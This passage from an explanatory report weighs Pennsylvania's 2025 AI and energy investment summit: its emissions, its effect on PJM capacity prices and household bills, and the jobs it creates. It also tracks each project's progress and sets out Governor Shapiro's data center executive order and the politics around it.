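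Supporters correctly reply that gas is cleaner than coal. The 800-pound limit is well under half of what a typical coal plant emits for the same electricity. The memo also lists annual cuts of 889 tons of nitrogen oxides and nearly 3,000 tons of carbon monoxide, measured against the 2021 and 2022 emissions of the coal plant that used to stand on the site. That plant closed in July 2023, so the new plant would increase emissions from the site's current level.

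The developer also told the state that wind and solar could not supply power on demand without storage, and that an equivalent solar project would need 13,380 acres instead of about 200. The land requirement is a serious point, but the storage objection is really about cost, since batteries exist. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum answered at the summit that losing the AI race is the greater danger, but that is an argument for more power of any kind, not specifically for the gas that Homer City's owners chose.

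### Health near the wells

The gas comes from wells, and people who live near them have long complained of illness. Inside Climate News describes a growing body of research that links living near fracking with asthma, lower birth weights, leukemia, lymphoma and more frequent hospital stays. These associations are numerous, but they do not prove that a well caused any one person's illness. As attorney general, Shapiro led a grand jury investigation that heard from residents with rashes, nosebleeds and ulcers, and found that the state had failed to protect its citizens from the industry.

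The industry responded in general terms. Jim Welty, president of the Marcellus Shale Coalition, a gas trade group, said that with Pennsylvania gas "we can also continue to protect and enhance our environment", Hundt reported in *President Trump hails energy sector, investments during visit to CMU*. State officials were more specific about the Homer City plant, putting the combined cancer risk from breathing its emissions at 5 in 10 million, TribLive reported. That estimate is reassuring for people near the plant, but it doesn't cover the wells that will supply its gas.

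The summit's gas deals may not require many new wells, because EQT could redirect existing supply, though the company also planned to grow.

### Household electricity bills

This objection has the most numerical evidence, and it depends on how PJM, the regional grid operator, makes sure it has enough power plants.

PJM holds capacity auctions, in which plant owners promise that their plants will be available during a future year, normally about three years ahead. PJM forecasts the highest demand, adds a reserve and accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough capacity. Roughly, every accepted plant receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay according to their customers' share of peak demand and pass the cost on in bills.

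Suppose customers need 100 MW and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, so they pay $10,000 a day. A data center then adds 10 MW of demand, and the next available plant charges $150 per megawatt. PJM now pays $150 for all 110 MW, or $16,500 a day. The data center pays $1,500 of that. Everyone else's bill rises from $10,000 to $15,000, although they use no more electricity.

Real prices have risen much faster than in this example. The capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). In the latest auction, held in July 2026, it was $325 for the year from June 2028. PJM (2026) put the total at $16.4 billion and said it was still 6,831 MW short of the capacity its reliability standard requires.

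Joseph Bowring, PJM's market monitor, attributed $6.3 billion of that total, or 38 percent, to data centers. He also attributed to them $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, or 46 percent, Utility Dive reported. Those figures include unbuilt data centers, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand. In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of a 5,250 MW rise in forecast peak demand, according to PJM (2025).

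Households pay only part of this cost. Data centers pay for capacity too, and some suppliers have long-term contracts that shield them from the auction price. Utility Dive reported that capacity made up about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5 percent a year earlier, and wholesale costs are only part of a household bill.

Shapiro, whom environmental groups accused of siding with the gas industry, helped to save customers about $13 billion in the July 2026 auction through an agreement with PJM that led to a price cap. Without the cap, the auction would have cleared at about $555 and cost $29.7 billion, according to Utility Dive. The cap has a drawback, though. The auction attracted only 525 MW of new capacity, and Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research said that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to make money.

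The summit's supporters can answer that new power plants are the way to bring down high prices, and that the event was meant to get them built. This argument holds for plants that sell to the public grid, as those planned by PPL and Blackstone would. It is weaker for Homer City if most of the plant's power goes to its own data centers, as lawyers for the Clean Air Council expect. It doesn't apply to Google's deal, because the dams involved already exist.

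Others blame PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data on data centers, so it has some interest in clearing them of blame. The two explanations can both be true, because bad rules can make new demand more expensive than it needs to be.

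In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from these costs. Bowring said they could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules, and wanted a separate auction for data centers that don't bring their own power. In late November consumer advocates from five states, including Pennsylvania, asked federal regulators to order a separate auction and postpone PJM's capacity auction due on 9 December, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM objected that regulators could not settle such a "sweeping change" in less than two weeks.

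### Few permanent jobs

Data centers cost a lot and employ few people once they open. CoreWeave's $6 billion project in Lancaster would create 175 permanent jobs, or about $34 million of investment per job. Blackstone's $25 billion would create 3,000 jobs, at about $8 million each. GE Vernova's factory in Charleroi, also on the summit list, would create 250 jobs at no more than $400,000 each.

These ratios are a little unfair to data centers, since the money spent on chips would never have paid local wages. But that is also a reason not to judge the state's gain by the size of an investment. At the summit McCormick spoke of "hundreds of thousands of jobs" that people could keep for decades, but all the job figures on his own list, temporary and permanent, add up to fewer than 70,000.

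The reply on behalf of the building trades is that construction jobs are good jobs. Developers promised 10,000 of them at Homer City, and Blackstone promised 6,000. Electricians and pipefitters move from site to site anyway, so ten years of building could be a large part of a career. Shapiro made a similar case, noting that 62 percent of adults in the state have no college degree. Even Feridun, in a later public comment, counted the building trades among the few groups for whom Pennsylvania really was "AI ready". The reply is strong as long as the projects go ahead, but weaker for a town that wants steady work after the crews leave.

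The evidence on the economic benefits of Pennsylvania's last gas boom is mixed. According to industry studies, gas accounted for 123,000 jobs and about 3 percent of the state's economy in 2022. The Ohio River Valley Institute, a research group focused on Appalachia, found that job growth in the fracking region of Pennsylvania and neighboring states lagged the rest of the country's between 2008 and 2019. Both findings can be true, because an industry can employ many people in a region that is losing other jobs.

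Local tax revenue may be a better argument for data centers than jobs, because the centers bring valuable buildings and few new residents who need schools. The amount a town collects depends on the exemptions it has to honor, and Republican state lawmakers were introducing bills the week of the summit to give AI data centers new tax breaks.

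## What has happened to the projects since?

On 10 July 2026, Senator Dave McCormick's office announced that 19 of the 20 summit investments were on track, "with construction and hiring underway". The exception was the data center in York County, whose site has a new owner.

The office's project update has only 17 entries. The total is 20 if the entry that combines grants from Anthropic and Meta with Google's AI lessons and a training academy counts as four. Anthropic's $2 million and Blackstone's $25 billion would then each count as one project.

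Progress looks less impressive when measured in dollars than in number of projects. The office does not report that construction has begun at Blackstone's sites, at Shippingport, at York, on the Limerick uprate or on Westinghouse's reactors. These five items account for $41.6 billion of the $93.5 billion on the summit list, or 44 percent. Some may still be on schedule, since Blackstone only expected to start building by the end of 2028. "On track" is therefore a fair description of most of the list, but "construction and hiring underway" is not true of all 19 projects.

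In February 2026, Technical.ly found that some projects were moving through regulatory steps while others had given no public update. The table below shows where each project stood by early December. Most entries rely on the July update from McCormick's office, which has an interest in reporting good news. Later, more independent reports cover Homer City and Salem Township.

| Project | Stage | Latest position |
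|---|---|---|
| Homer City | Under construction | Two of seven main turbines in place; data centers under county review |
| CoreWeave, Lancaster | Under construction | First phase being built |
| Carlisle hub | Under construction | Work begun; could grow from 1.35 GW to nearly 1.8 GW |
| FirstEnergy | Under way | Grid upgrades in progress |
| Enbridge | Under way | Pipeline projects now named |
| GE Vernova | Under way | Charleroi factory has grown; company bought another site for $70 million |
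| Google and Brookfield | Contracted | 20-year power purchase agreement in place |
| Westinghouse | Financed in part | Federal partnership and loans |
| Blackstone and QTS, Salem Township | Planning | Land bought, local approvals obtained |
| Shippingport | Planning | Plant "on track"; separate data center proposed |
| Limerick | Planning | Uprate "proceeding" |
| PPL grid work | Unclear | More data centers waiting to connect |
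| Capital Power | Unclear | Upgrade "on track" |
| Equinor | Unclear | Stake in Pennsylvania gas fields |
| TC Energy | Unclear | Second, larger project announced |
| Grants and training | Partly under way | Courses running; academy in development |
| York County | Sold | No new plan announced |

Several of these updates concern something other than the original pledge. As evidence of progress on TC Energy's $400 million modernization, McCormick's office cites a different project, worth $1.5 billion. For PPL's grid spending, it cites 28.3 GW of data centers waiting to connect, which shows demand but not work done. Equinor's stake in existing gas fields does not by itself produce more gas. FirstEnergy's update is better evidence of growth because the company raised its capital plan from $28 billion to about $36 billion. However, that plan covers all its states, and the office does not give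 Pennsylvania's share of the increase.

### Homer City

Homer City is the most visible success. Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026) describes it as the largest gas-fired power plant under construction in the United States. McCormick's office counted about 1,300 workers there in July. That number reached 1,800 by early September, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Homer City plant’s redevelopment now fueled by 1,800 contractors and tradespeople* (2026), and more than 2,000 by late October. WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026) reported that the first two turbines were in place by 19 November. The owners aim to start generating power in 2028.

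All of this progress is on the plant itself, but the item on the summit list was the plant's $15 billion gas deal with EQT. McCormick's office does not say whether the two companies have since signed a contract that sets a price.

The office says up to 800 MW of the plant's more than 4 GW, less than a fifth, would go to the public grid. The plant will therefore do little to ease the regional shortage behind rising bills, although the grid would not have to supply the data centers next door.

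Those data centers are still a proposal. In September Amazon Web Services was "considering" 39 of them, according to WDAD's *Amazon, Homer City Generation Reps Talk Details on Power Plant* (2026). The plan that Indiana County accepted for review in October has 36, and the 90-day review should end on 12 January 2027. If the county rejects the plan or Amazon backs out, the owners will have a plant that can generate several times the 800 MW they plan to send to the grid, and they will need another customer for the rest.

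Some neighbors hope the county will refuse. They formed a group in November 2025, and Concerned Residents of Western PA's *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026) sets out their case. Two of the planned data center buildings would stand in a floodway near Two Lick Creek. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes gas plants like this one, estimates that the plant could take up to 34 million gallons a day from that creek for cooling and lose up to 27 million of them to evaporation. These figures are for the day of highest use and exclude any water the data centers would use. The developer also wants permission to release up to 6.84 million gallons a day of heated water into Blacklick Creek.

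The group also cites an Earthjustice projection of 10.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is about two-thirds of what the plant would emit running at full power all year, which seems reasonable for a plant that runs most of the time. Challenges to the air permit are still pending. A spokesperson for the developer told Technical.ly that the company holds open houses and public meetings and works with local leaders, first responders and unions.

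### Salem Township

Blackstone's QTS has spent heavily in Salem Township, Luzerne County, but so far on land. It paid $586 million for its site in the spring of 2026, according to Bisnow's *Salem Township Approves 4,500-Acre Data Center District* (2026). McCormick's office puts the purchase at roughly 1,700 acres, or about $345,000 an acre. The total price is a little over 2 percent of Blackstone's $25 billion, but a company would be unlikely to pay that much for land it did not intend to build on. The township already has a nuclear plant, a gas plant and their power lines.

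Salem also has the clearest local support for data centers. On 27 October the township's supervisors voted to nearly triple the district where developers may build them, to almost 5,000 acres. Supporters, many in orange "Data Center Yes!" shirts, dominated the meeting.

The vote helps a neighboring site called Salem 3, not the land QTS already owns. A group representing 194 landowning families wants to sell Salem 3 for $1.4 billion, an average of more than $7 million per family. Much of the enthusiasm therefore comes from people with land to sell. The group has also offered the community $43 million in benefits, including $12 million for a small hospital. The hospital could matter to residents with no land to sell, because the nearby Berwick hospital closed in 2022.

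There is less evidence of progress on the other half of Blackstone's plan, the gas plants it would build with PPL. McCormick's office says the venture is growing but names no plant, site or customer.

### The other large projects

McCormick's office says the first phase of CoreWeave's data center in Lancaster is under construction. That phase is about a third of the possible full size, so its construction does not show that CoreWeave will spend the whole $6 billion.

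The office expects the converted coal plant at Shippingport to generate over 3.5 GW, with much of it going to the grid. Aligned, a developer, has since proposed Project Phoenix, a data center beside the plant that would cost roughly $10 billion and was not on the summit list. The data center would give the plant a large customer, which makes the conversion more likely to go ahead.

The evidence for Limerick is weaker. Federal regulators have approved Constellation's $167 million plan to modernize the plant's digital systems, but the approval does not allow the plant to raise its output. McCormick's office says the increase in output is "proceeding" and does not mention the customers Constellation was looking for in July 2025.

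Since the summit, Westinghouse has signed a partnership with the federal government worth up to $80 billion and obtained $17.5 billion in federal loans. This federal support makes its plan for ten reactors much more credible, but McCormick's office still names no Pennsylvania site for any of them.

Google's hydropower deal needed the least work to count as delivered, because the dams were already running.

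The York County site is the only clear setback. McCormick's office reports the sale of the site and says it is "awaiting further developments". A new owner could still build a data center there, but nobody has publicly promised to.

The office also lists projects "beyond the Summit", including NextEra's plan to spend up to $17 billion on a 4.3 GW power hub in the southwest and Amazon's $20 billion plan, which predates the summit.

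### Shapiro's change of policy

When Shapiro created the Permit Fast Track in November 2024, he held the signing ceremony at the site of Project Hazelnut, a planned data center in Luzerne County. *Shapiro’s pivot* (Malone, 2026) found that data centers later made up more than half of the projects the program approved. By October 2026, residents were opposing Project Hazelnut, and the governor had removed every data center from the program.

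Secrecy was one cause of the opposition, because it made local reviews hard for residents to trust. The news service The Center Square sent public records requests to municipalities hosting nine of the state's most prominent data center proposals. In nearly half of those places, officials or staff had signed nondisclosure agreements with companies, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Out of the conversation’* (2026).

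City & State PA (2026) reported that Shapiro outlined a set of standards in his February budget address. He called them the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development requirements, or GRID, and his administration published the details on 27 May. In May he also visited Archbald, a borough facing several data center proposals, to hear from residents.

The environmental group PennFuture wanted a moratorium until the state had firmer rules. It called the state's data center standards "unenforceable" because they were neither laws nor regulations, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Shapiro administration releases development standards for data centers*. In July the state passed a modest law. It requires data centers to report their energy use every year and PJM to tell state regulators more about its demand forecasts, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Pennsylvania data centers face increased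 oversight under new law*.

Shapiro went further on 18 August, signing an executive order that removed all AI data centers from the Fast Track, barred nondisclosure agreements and tied state permits to the GRID standards. Developers who accept the standards must pay the full cost of the power plants and lines their projects need. They must also consult residents early, hire and train local workers, sign community benefit agreements and meet strict limits on water use.

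The order encourages developers to sign a binding agreement with the Department of Environmental Protection by slowing the permit process for those who refuse. If a developer signs, the department can review its permit applications as they come in, while the municipality is still deciding, but will not issue a permit until the local approvals are complete. A developer who won't sign must get every local approval and have all its applications in order before the state begins its review.

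The law firm K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Data Center Executive Order Adds New Development and Permitting Requirements* (2026) concluded that the order is not a formal moratorium but can work like one for developers who refuse its standards. Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) stressed that a developer willing to wait can still build without accepting them. The order also answers only part of PennFuture's objection. A signed agreement binds the company and carries penalties, but a future governor could withdraw the order for everyone who has not signed.

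Shapiro told CBS News that he had seen "too many developers who are trying to bulldoze our community". His office's figures suggest that speculation was a problem. According to the Office of Governor Josh Shapiro's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order* (2026), public databases listed more than 100 proposals, and 58 had been in contact with the department. Only 15 had applied for a permit, and five had every permit they needed for their first phase, so the order came early enough to affect most of the proposals.

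In late October, Malone found that none of the data centers formerly on the Fast Track had signed up to the standards. On 4 December, the state announced four binding agreements, three with Amazon and one with QTS for Salem Township. All four projects already had their local approvals, according to PA Environment Digest's *Shapiro Administration Secures Binding Agreements With Amazon Data Centers* (2026). The agreements show that two of the largest developers would rather accept the conditions than wait.

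### Which summit projects the new rules reach

The August order covers new permit applications from data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. QTS's campus in Salem Township is the first project on the summit list known to have accepted its terms. The order would also apply to the data centers proposed at Homer City and Shippingport, and to any plan by York's new owner, when they seek new permits. Amazon's December agreements could set the standard for its later projects in western Pennsylvania, as Jad (2026) reported in *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro’s data center requirements*, and Homer City is the obvious candidate.

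The order does not reopen permits that developers already hold, so it should affect the construction already under way at Lancaster and Carlisle only where later phases need new ones. It also applies through Pennsylvania's sales tax exemption for data center equipment, because the state will now require applicants for the exemption to meet the GRID standards. At the state's 6 percent rate, a company saves $60 million on each $1 billion of exempt equipment. For a project like CoreWeave's, which spends much of its money on chips, that could matter more than a permit, unless the company has already secured the exemption.

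The order, the main state policy on data centers, does not apply to the Homer City gas plant, which got its air permit nine months earlier and is not a data center. It also does not cover the dams, Limerick, Westinghouse, the pipelines or the utilities' grid plans. The order therefore excludes more than 60 percent of the summit's headline investment total.

The utilities may face new rules by another route. Shapiro's order directs his energy watchdog to press the Public Utility Commission, which regulates the utilities, for a system that cuts power to data centers before other customers in a shortage. *PA consumer advocate challenges PPL over data center costs* (Keith, 2026) reported on 18 November that the state's consumer advocate had filed a complaint seeking binding rules that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades. If the complaint succeeds, it could change who pays for part of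 PPL's $6.8 billion.

### The election and McCormick's later position

Data centers became an issue in the race for governor, but neither candidate ran on the summit's message of speed. Shapiro had issued his order, and his Republican opponent, state treasurer Stacy Garrity, had called for a "pause" after also welcoming the industry for a time. Many Democratic legislators wanted to go further than Shapiro and impose moratoriums of up to three years. Trump supported Garrity while continuing to argue for more data centers.

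Shapiro won on 3 November, but his victory is weak evidence that voters preferred his conditions to a pause, because people choose a governor for many reasons. The two candidates' positions are more informative, because sixteen months after the summit both had decided that unconditional support for data centers would not help them win.

McCormick, who had pressed for speed at the summit, also changed his emphasis. At a roundtable in Philadelphia on 30 November 2026, he still called data centers potential "economic engines" but said the most important thing was that local leaders should decide whether to have them, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick* (2026). He expects to be the top Republican on the Senate's energy committee from January, which would give his view some weight in Washington.

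McCormick and Shapiro now hold similar positions on local consent. Shapiro's order makes local approval a condition of every new state permit for a large data center, and McCormick would also leave the choice to local officials. He cited Homer City as a place where people are embracing data centers. The building trades are, but residents there had been organizing against the project for a year, and the county had not yet decided on Amazon's plan.
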